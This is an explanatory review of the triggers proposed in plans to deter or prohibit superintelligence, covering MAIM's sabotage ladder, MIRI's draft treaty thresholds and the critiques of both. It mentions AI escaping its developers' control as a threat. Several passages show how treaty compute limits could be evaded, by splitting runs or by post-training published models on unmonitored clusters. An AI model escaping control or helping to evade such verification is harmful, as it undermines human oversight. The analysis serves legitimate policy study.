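# Triggers proposed in published plans for deterring or prohibiting superintelligence

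## What is a trigger, and which published plans propose one?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built one, but many leading AI companies say they mean to, and since 2023 a small literature has developed on how governments might stop them, or stop each other. Some writers want states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt, while others want a treaty that bans such attempts. Both kinds of plan depend on a trigger, the event or level that sets off a response such as an inspection, a sanction or an airstrike. Governments that have only promised to stop "dangerous AI development" will be arguing about what the phrase covers just when they need to act.

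### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what officials observe, how much of it counts, who decides that someone has reached that level, what happens next, and when the rule lapses. An old arms-control agreement illustrates all five elements and some of the problems they can cause.

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Each side agreed not to conduct any underground weapon test with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The other side's seismologists worked out the yield from the shaking of the ground. Each government judged the other's compliance using its own "national technical means" (the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensing) and promised not to interfere with the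 other's. The treaty sets no penalty for a violation. A government with doubts could make inquiries and ask for consultations, and it could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty ran for five years at a time and renewed automatically unless one side gave notice or the two agreed on something broader to replace it.

The treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, but yields were hard to predict and to measure. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either could demand consultations about them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Van der Vink and Paine note that specialists call this the "whoops" clause. Estimating yields from a distance was a bigger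 problem. The conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the work into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its size. At the 150-kiloton limit, detection and identification were easy, but the size estimates were "remarkably contentious". An explosion's seismic signal depends on the rock it travels through, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts who neglected the geology of the Soviet test site had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly accused Moscow of cheating. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two governments had negotiated a new protocol with on-site inspection of any test planned above 35 kilotons.

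Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California, cite the treaty as a precedent for a limit on AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that a numerical cap prevents disputes over the meaning of words. The treaty's record partly supports this, since no one disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but there was still a dispute over whether the Soviet Union had exceeded that limit.

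The analogy is also weaker when it comes to tolerating small violations. A bomb test somewhat over the limit leaves both countries about where they were, so a "whoops" clause carries little risk. Scher and colleagues hold that no one can be allowed to break out to superintelligence even once. On their view, an AI treaty could allow small overshoots only if its limit were well below the dangerous level, which is partly why they propose a low limit.

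### The plans in order of date

The earliest plan is an opinion article that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published in TIME magazine in March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, which he thought was far too short. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an end to all large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. Governments would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use in training. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient and allow no exemptions, even for themselves or their militaries. If they learned from intelligence that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

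Yudkowsky's proposal already contains most of a trigger. The members' intelligence services would judge whether a cluster is under construction, and the response, bombing it, is specific. But he didn't set the level at which the trigger applies, because he gave no figure for the cap or for the size of cluster that would justify bombing. Much of the later writing tries to set that level or to design a trigger that doesn't need one.

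Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would cap training computation worldwide. In 2024, Miotti and other co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a longer policy plan for preventing the development of superintelligence. Both plans are prohibitions.

The main text of the deterrence family is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), written for national security officials. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper also proposes keeping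 AI chips away from terrorists and strengthening a state's own economy and military. It does not claim to settle what would trigger sabotage. One table lists defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended problem with no technical fix, rather than a tame technical task.

Two more texts appeared that spring. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argued against building superintelligence before the world is ready for it. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. It describes what finally makes the American and Chinese governments act, which can be compared with the triggers that other writers recommend, although the forecast itself doesn't propose a rule.

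In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute opened its *Statement on Superintelligence* for signature. The statement is a single sentence asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 70,000 people have signed it. Unlike Yudkowsky, who specified the response but not the level that would trigger it, the statement specifies almost nothing except when the ban should end.

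In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the fullest draft, a model treaty with articles, definitions and commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, put large collections of chips under inspection and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. The team offers the text as an illustration for negotiators to rework and describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

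No government has adopted any of these plans, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, maintain that MAIM already describes the situation the AI powers are in, whether or not any of them has agreed to it. If they are right, a trigger that no one has written down may already be in force, which is a strong reason to find out what it is.

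### What counts as superintelligence

The definitions of superintelligence show why building one would not work as the trigger for action. It would otherwise be the simplest trigger, since all these writers want to prevent roughly that.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The preamble to the Statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is a somewhat different bar, since a system might beat the typical person by a wide margin and still lose to the best mathematician alive. The institute's press release (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), which its website dates to March 2026, sets a lower bar than the preamble. It drops "significantly" and requires superiority at only "most" cognitive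 tasks. An AI that outdid every human in mathematics, programming and law but was poor at a third of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. The difference hardly matters for a petition, but a prosecutor or a general would need to know which wording applied.

Scher and colleagues use a familiar kind of definition in their introduction, but their operative article defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based directly on the outcome they fear and doesn't require counting tasks. It would cover a system with large gaps in its abilities if the abilities it had were enough to destroy humanity.

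These wordings share a defect as triggers, because each describes the powers of a finished system, which officials can confirm only once the system exists. By then the harm that the plan was designed to prevent may be under way, and under the MIRI wording a conclusive demonstration would leave nobody to respond to it. Developers could give earlier warning if they could forecast a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit training on that basis, but that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing a model partway through training helps somewhat. However, *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's critique of the deterrence plan, points out that developers can raise a model's abilities considerably after the main training is over, in ways that they do not entirely foresee. A foreign government has to guess at both the model's current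 abilities and these later gains from outside.

The MIRI treaty deals with the problem through a legal presumption. Anyone who breaks its limits on AI training without authorization "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence states the treaty's purpose, and the trigger is something inspectors can measure.

### Measuring computation

The most common stand-in is the amount of computation used in training. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It begins with pre-training on very large datasets, followed by post-training, which adapts the model or improves particular skills. Under the MIRI draft, any new training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training. Using a finished model (called inference) and writing better instructions for it are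 not training, because neither changes its parameters.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues measure the speed of the hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Multiplying the hardware's speed by the time it runs gives the total FLOP, just as multiplying a car's speed by its driving time gives the distance.

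Take 16 such chips, the largest group that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored:

- 16 chips × 990 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second
- 1.58 × 10^16 × 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP per day
- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP per day ≈ 7.3 days

A rack of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025 can perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft would require official approval, in about a week. This estimate assumes that the chips run at full speed all week, which real chips never do. Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days, but they assume that the developer keeps the chips busy half the time and uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

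The same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the draft forbids a training run altogether. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than three hours. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows how fast its owner could break a limit on training. To tell whether the owner has broken it, the inspector also needs to know what the chips were running and for how long.

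### Three tests for a red line

A plan that relies on threats puts a further demand on its trigger, because the rival has to know about it beforehand. A trigger that one state announces to another is a red line. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI draws on the general theory of deterrence for a checklist of seven conditions. Four concern the threat and the state on the receiving end: whether the threatening state is able to carry out its threat, whether it has the will, whether the damage would outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and whether the rival responds to costs and benefits at all. The other three are tests of the red line:

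1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. The threatening state can communicate the line clearly.

MIRI illustrates deterrence with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack and the implicit red line is the start of one, so China cannot attack without crossing the line. An invasion fleet would also be easy to detect. The communication is less clear because the United States deliberately keeps its policy ambiguous, but neither side could mistake a large amphibious assault for ordinary activity.

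A red line at superintelligence itself passes the first test but fails the second, for the reasons already given. A large cluster of chips passes the second test, because it is a physical object that draws a great deal of power and a government can state its permitted size in a sentence. It passes the first test only if no one can build superintelligence without a great many chips, which may not remain true. This trigger would also cover work that no one objects to, because the same chips run existing models for ordinary customers.

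MIRI concludes that states should draw their red lines early, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accept the loss of some of AI's benefits. MIRI is not neutral, because seven months later its own team published a treaty built around chips and computation. But the tests do not depend on that treaty, which also has difficulty meeting them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster too small to matter when the treaty is signed would, three years later, be able to do what had required a cluster 27 times its size.

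## What would provoke sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

Under MAIM, a particular use of chips, rather than the chips themselves, would provoke sabotage. This red line comes much later than MIRI would like. Hendrycks and colleagues never state the trigger in one place, so readers have to assemble it from the expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy*, revised in April 2025, and from Hendrycks's later defenses of the paper.

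### What counts as provocation

*Superintelligence Strategy* usually calls a target a "destabilizing AI project". It doesn't define the phrase, but it says a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". On this wording, the trigger is a foreign government's opinion, and since any one rival is enough, the threshold is that of the most nervous rival. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in AI. A government that close behind might watch a worrying project for some time before acting, but Russia might not wait. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI program might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

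The offending state is seeking a "strategic monopoly", in which even its rivals' nuclear deterrent fails, perhaps because new sensors reveal where their missile submarines are. AI might also help a state to design weapons that subdue its adversaries but leave their nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance". They argue that under MAIM no power would dare to grab for strategic monopoly, which might mean that subnuclear dominance is tolerable. But they also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and a state facing subnuclear dominance would certainly have such a disadvantage.

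A bid for superintelligence counts as a provocation even if it fails. "Superintelligence Strategy" considers an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, proposed in 2024. In one branch of the paper's decision tree, China leaves the project alone and the Americans keep control of their AIs but gain neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Global power hardly shifts, yet Beijing condemns the bid as a severe escalation. A declared project would be easy to spot because the government would have announced that it sought dominance, but a private company could do the same research without saying so.

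Only one of the authors' descriptions names an activity. An "intelligence recursion" is AI research that has become fully automated, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. The authors distinguish it from today's research, in which AIs assist people. Their illustration starts with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, which a developer then copies 10,000 times:

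- 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000, so the copies do as much work as a million human researchers
- at an overall speed-up of only 10 times, 10 years of AI progress takes 1 year

They don't derive the second line from the first. Presumably much of the extra labor would go to waste because the copies would repeat each other's work or wait for experiments to finish. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would transform a race. Suppose the United States starts six months ahead and runs its research at ten times the normal pace, while China stays at the normal pace. After half a year, the United States has made five years of progress and China has made half a year, so the lead has grown from six months to five years.

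In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the plan argued that the danger to a state comes from this gap, whatever the absolute level of its rival's AI. If so, no absolute level can serve as the trigger, because the same project would be harmless to a country just behind it but intolerable to one far behind. The fear of losing control doesn't depend on the gap, because an AI that escaped its developers would threaten everyone, including their allies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a "full-throttle" recursion. A government could therefore fear fully automated research on both grounds, which is the best argument for putting the trigger there.

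The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists three "critical capabilities" on which policy should depend: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. MIRI mentions the list when it reconstructs the red line. The three are probably not all meant as triggers for sabotage, since an AI with a virologist's expertise would then be a reason to attack another country. The paper's discussion of virology is mostly about terrorists, and the remedies it proposes are to vet customers and to keep the parameters of dangerous models off the internet. The paper also rejects the idea that the great powers would pause voluntarily once tests revealed a hazardous ability such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. Automated research is the only item on the list that is also part of the paper's argument for deterrence.

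Hendrycks later confirmed this reading in a post on X, which MIRI quotes, giving "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He added that the process would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Like the earlier figure of 10,000, "thousands" is only an illustration. He set no minimum number of AIs or minimum speed-up, and he didn't say how much of the work humans would have to do for the research to count as merely assisted. Of the five parts of a trigger, the plan specifies what officials should look for but leaves each rival to judge how much of it counts.

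### How the response escalates

The authors say much more about the response. They arrange "maiming attacks", their term for attacks on a rival's AI project, on a ladder that begins with spying:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage that degrades the project.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
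5. Broader hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they deny advocating any attack. They liken their work to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which analyzed a standoff without recommending nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting sabotage or recommending it. The difference affects the trigger, because someone predicting sabotage has to identify what would really frighten a government, while someone recommending it has to pick a trigger that a government could sensibly announce.

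The ladder ranks only the attacker's actions and doesn't match them to events at the other country's laboratories. A government couldn't learn from it whether a trial with a few hundred automated researchers would bring covert sabotage or a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja partly fill this gap by saying that states should signal which situations would bring more severe sabotage, but they leave it to the states to list those situations.

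Hendrycks and colleagues identify one provocation that satellites could see. A state that meant to race for superintelligence might bury its data centers to protect them from attack. They say this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. During construction, rivals could sabotage the site or threaten something else its owner values. Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to agree not to build such fortifications, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state which hardens its projects and rejects demands for transparency has confirmed its belligerent intentions, and that others could then consider "sober next steps".

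In practice, then, MAIM has a second trigger, which is easier to observe than automated research but ambiguous in a different way, because a company that wants to keep out thieves adopts many of the same security measures as a state that is hiding a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges AI companies to improve their security so that terrorists can't steal their models. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written after the September 2025 reply, Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should advise American companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other nations can see what they are doing.

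The plan is meant to spare data centers that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, which would identify these sites. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that no one was hiding missile deployments. They suggest that AI inspectors could eventually examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing trade or military secrets. They also want large data centers built in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger a city.

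The exemption depends on how the chips are used, which an owner can change with new software. The owner could use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated researchers in the afternoon. Inspections would have to be continuous, or at least unpredictable, to show more than what the chips were doing on the day of a visit.

### Is the line too vague?

Three critiques from 2025 criticize the line itself. In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis objects that waiting until automated research is under way means reacting at the last possible moment. He also predicts "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Each new AI model speeds up its developers' research somewhat, and there may be no particular day when assisted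 research becomes automated.

If AIs proposed, ran and interpreted every experiment in a laboratory while fifty employees clicked to approve them, the work might still count as assisted research under a literal reading of the definition. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a recursion more loosely, as a time when human oversight is "minimal". That would probably cover this laboratory, but lawyers and diplomats could dispute what "minimal" means.

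MIRI considers setting the trigger for sabotage earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, and finds that this doesn't help much. A company trying to build the best programming model is also likely to produce one that is better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to. Setting the trigger there would rule out much ordinary progress, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve.

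In the third critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers how states could misjudge a rival's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design that put China ahead. Arnold thinks the fear of missing a breakthrough could drive both sides to strike early, since each would expect the other to attack as soon as it suspected one. He calls for clear thresholds for action.

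Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits and his center funds. They argue that automated research is a usable red line, because disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Courts likewise enforce laws that use imprecise words such as "reasonable".

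The power-grid example does answer the demand for precise triggers, because an adversary who knows roughly what would bring retaliation, but not exactly how far it can go, may keep well away. Delaney similarly points out that no one has specified what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia is probably more careful than it would be if incursions went unpunished.

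In both examples, however, the threatening state can see the act. Radar picks up the jet, and a grid failure would be obvious without an inspector. The uncertainty is about how much provocation the victim will bear. Under MAIM, a government would also be unsure whether the provocation had happened at all, and the accused state could deny it. Beijing and Washington would lack the evidence and the judge that courts rely on to decide what was reasonable in a given case. Vagueness about where the line is may be harmless or even useful, but the line would still be difficult to monitor.

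American threats like the one in the grid example could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite one, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason to doubt that China would dare to carry out maiming attacks. A cyberattack on the power plants that supply data centers is on the third rung of the MAIM ladder. If ambiguous nuclear threats are good at preventing attacks on American infrastructure, they should help to prevent that one too.

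If talks have failed to clarify what each side will not accept, Hendrycks and Khoja would, as a last resort, rely on the early attacks to show the rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney agrees that gradual escalation could communicate this. But the second rung of the escalation ladder is covert. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some forms of sabotage partly because training runs are already unpredictable and the damage may leave few signs of intrusion. A developer that blames a failed run on a software bug would not know it had crossed a line. Signaling would therefore have to start with overt attacks on the third rung, or with a private warning that accompanied the covert attacks and revealed who was behind them.

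Hendrycks and Khoja answer the concern that the line is too close to the danger by arguing that most projections allow months to years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. If the two do turn out to be too close, they add, the inspections that MAIM encourages would let states enforce other lines with wider safety margins. Here they concede a good deal to MIRI, which wanted earlier lines from the start. Whether states could get the inspections remains in dispute.

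### Which comes first, the threat or the inspection?

MIRI argues that this part of the plan is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to get those inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect. The only alternative MIRI sees is to threaten targets not clearly connected with dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centers or assets outside the industry, until the rival lets inspectors in. MIRI considers this unprecedented and compares it to blackmail.

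Hendrycks and Khoja's account of how the regime would develop contains an answer to the circularity, though they don't name the problem. Deterrence starts with what each state can do alone. They write that security at most AI companies is lax and that a well-resourced government can get at their information. Spying would reveal the largest and least careful projects, which is enough to support a rough threat. That threat leads to some transparency, which makes a more exact threat possible, and the process repeats. States that wanted to avoid a panicked race would have their own reasons to cooperate.

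This could work if the first step holds, but that step depends on security remaining poor during the years when AI companies have the most to protect. The harder a project is to penetrate, the more other states would want to know about it. If the first step fails, they would have to rely on the second trigger, hardening combined with a refusal to be inspected. A government can observe a refusal without any inspectors. But it would then be threatening a country for keeping secrets, which a country may do for many reasons, including fear of the sabotage itself. MIRI's objection still applies if the trigger is automated research alone, but it has less force if the trigger is refusing inspection. That second version would be a different plan from the one most readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* have in mind.

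*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organization RAND, objects to the threat on other grounds, calling it "unilateral and coercive" in passages that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance, not the threat, is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defense. Their reply assumes that the saboteur has identified a bid correctly. If it has mistaken a cloud service for a bid, it has attacked a country that was doing nothing wrong.

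Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND commentary's concern about premature attacks, and Arnold's about poor visibility, by saying that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers. They are right that governments would spy on each other and misread what they found even without MAIM. But they also recommend MAIM as a way to make the race more stable, so they need to show that a government using their trigger would make fewer mistakes than one acting on its own fears. They point to dialogue, inspections and an escalation ladder. Dialogue would help most, because rivals could then ask about a suspicious data center before attacking it.

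### Would the threat be enough?

Even a line that everyone could see would have little effect if crossing it were worth the punishment. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI program as by having a rival sabotage it, since it loses the program either way. It might therefore as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

A model of nuclear deterrence helps to show how much this matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the value that victory must have before a nuclear first strike pays:

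V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 10 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 120. If the chance drops to one in ten, victory must be worth more than 1,000. If a country's missiles would survive an attack, its enemy's π approaches zero and V*, the value that victory must exceed, grows without limit.

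According to the same paper, this kind of deterrence fails in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the winner would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because the rival acts while it still can. The timing of the trigger is therefore vital, because a response after the leader has won would come too late.

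The formula also applies to a state deciding whether to continue an AI project under threat of sabotage. Let π be the chance the state finishes before its rivals stop it, and D the extra harm it suffers if they do. If Rehman and colleagues are right, D is close to zero and the formula shrinks to V* = I / π. A government that valued superintelligence at fifty times the cost of pursuing it would carry on unless its rivals could cut its chance of finishing to 2 percent or less. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of the model. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going.

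Threatening assets outside AI would raise D. MIRI points out that this changes the strategy from denial, which aims to make the attempt fail, to punishment, which aims to make the state regret the attempt even if it succeeds. Punishment carries a greater risk of escalation, and governments would have more reason to insist on certainty before using it. A vague trigger is easier to accept for slowing a training run than for attacking a country's ports.

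Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals reserved their most severe threats for automated research, it might also choose a slower method that left people in charge. This aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence, and salami slicing undermines it less, because a state that advances in small steps, with people checking each one, partly fulfills the threat's purpose.

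In a later essay, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. These figures are his judgment and are not based on data. His earlier essay with Wildeford listed unclear red lines among MAIM's core defects, while the later one treats them as one of several reasons to doubt that China's attacks would cause such a delay. He still calls automated research "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a trigger, but he now counters this with the two replies about ambiguity and gradual escalation.

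### The debate in 2026

People who work on AI disagree about this trigger for much the same reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found participants divided over red lines for autonomous AI research. One, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. Attempts to make Hendrycks's example more precise run into this problem. A rule against using more than 5,000 AIs for AI research would be clear, but a developer could comply with it by using slightly fewer, faster AIs.

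The argument was still unresolved in October 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both MIRI's critique and *Superintelligence Strategy* for readers who want "different views".

Two of the three RAND critics have turned to strategies that rely less on attacking at the right moment. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to rely on resilience. A government confident it could withstand a rival's lead would feel less pressure to decide, on poor evidence, whether that rival had automated its research. Resilience offers less protection against an AI that no one controls, which is the danger that Hendrycks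 and colleagues expect from automated research whichever country starts it.

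## What would MIRI's draft agreement forbid, and at what level?

The model treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would trigger a response much earlier than MAIM would. A company could violate it after eight days of computing on two servers.

Most of the draft's triggers are numerical thresholds for either the computation in a training run or the chips in one place. The main exception is a ban on some kinds of research. A new Coalition Technical Body would apply the rules under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

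### The limits on training

Article IV sets three limits:

- Above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold), a government must report a training run in advance, and the run can't start until inspectors approve it.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, no one may post-train a model.
- Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold), no one may train a model at all.

Developers who stay below 10^22 FLOP don't have to tell anyone what they are doing.

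A report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Two on-site inspectors, one from the United States and one from China, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Once training starts, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is a trigger based on capability, but the draft doesn't define it, and it applies only to developers who have already let the inspectors in.

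The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is mainly aimed at models that already exist. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train as of mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty could recall those copies, but the limit would forbid people from improving them very much.

A developer couldn't lower its total by switching number formats, because the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. But Article IV has no rule requiring inspectors to treat separate runs as one. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each on the same model would total more than 10^23 FLOP, but the developer wouldn't have to report any of them. Inspectors might well treat them as a single run anyway.

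The Technical Body can authorize training above the top limit of 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. Either the United States or China can veto such an exception.

### Sixteen chips

A developer with enough chips could break any of these limits before inspectors arrived, so Article V obliges governments to find the chips first. It applies to "covered chip clusters", which are sets of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a building total exactly 16 H100s, so they are not covered, but adding a third would bring all three under the treaty. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded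 university lab and puts a single H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs.

Owning a larger cluster would be legal, and owners could go on running existing models. Each government would have 120 days to move every cluster in its territory into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. The violations would be hiding a cluster and splitting one up to get below the threshold. Under Article VII, owners would have to switch off chips if no one can verify what the chips are doing. Under Article VI, a factory would have to stop making AI chips if no one can track its output.

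The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. The draft assumes 8-bit numbers and chips that are busy half the time, which means 16 H100s perform about 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP per day. The table shows how long they and larger clusters would take to reach each limit. The draft's appendix gives figures for the lowest and highest limits, and the middle column is calculated from them.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
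|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

MIRI's case for 16 chips depends on the two years in the last column. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI points out that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

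The argument doesn't work for post-training. Someone could download a published model and post-train it past the forbidden level in 73 days, using about $500,000 worth of chips that the treaty lets them keep unmonitored. The commentary on Article V discusses the lowest and highest limits but not the post-training limit. It mentions that negotiators might need to lower the monitoring threshold to eight chips, but that would only lengthen the time to 146 days. For this violation to take two years as well, the threshold would have to be about 1.6 H100s, or roughly five to sixteen ordinary PCs. Memory may offer some protection, since the largest published models might be too big to train on 16 chips, but the treaty's unit measures only speed.

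Finding the small clusters would also take longer than Article V allows. Under an appendix to the draft, authorities would monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day one and all those above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, but they would have two years to find the clusters between 16 and 100. A hidden cluster of 90 chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 130 days. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

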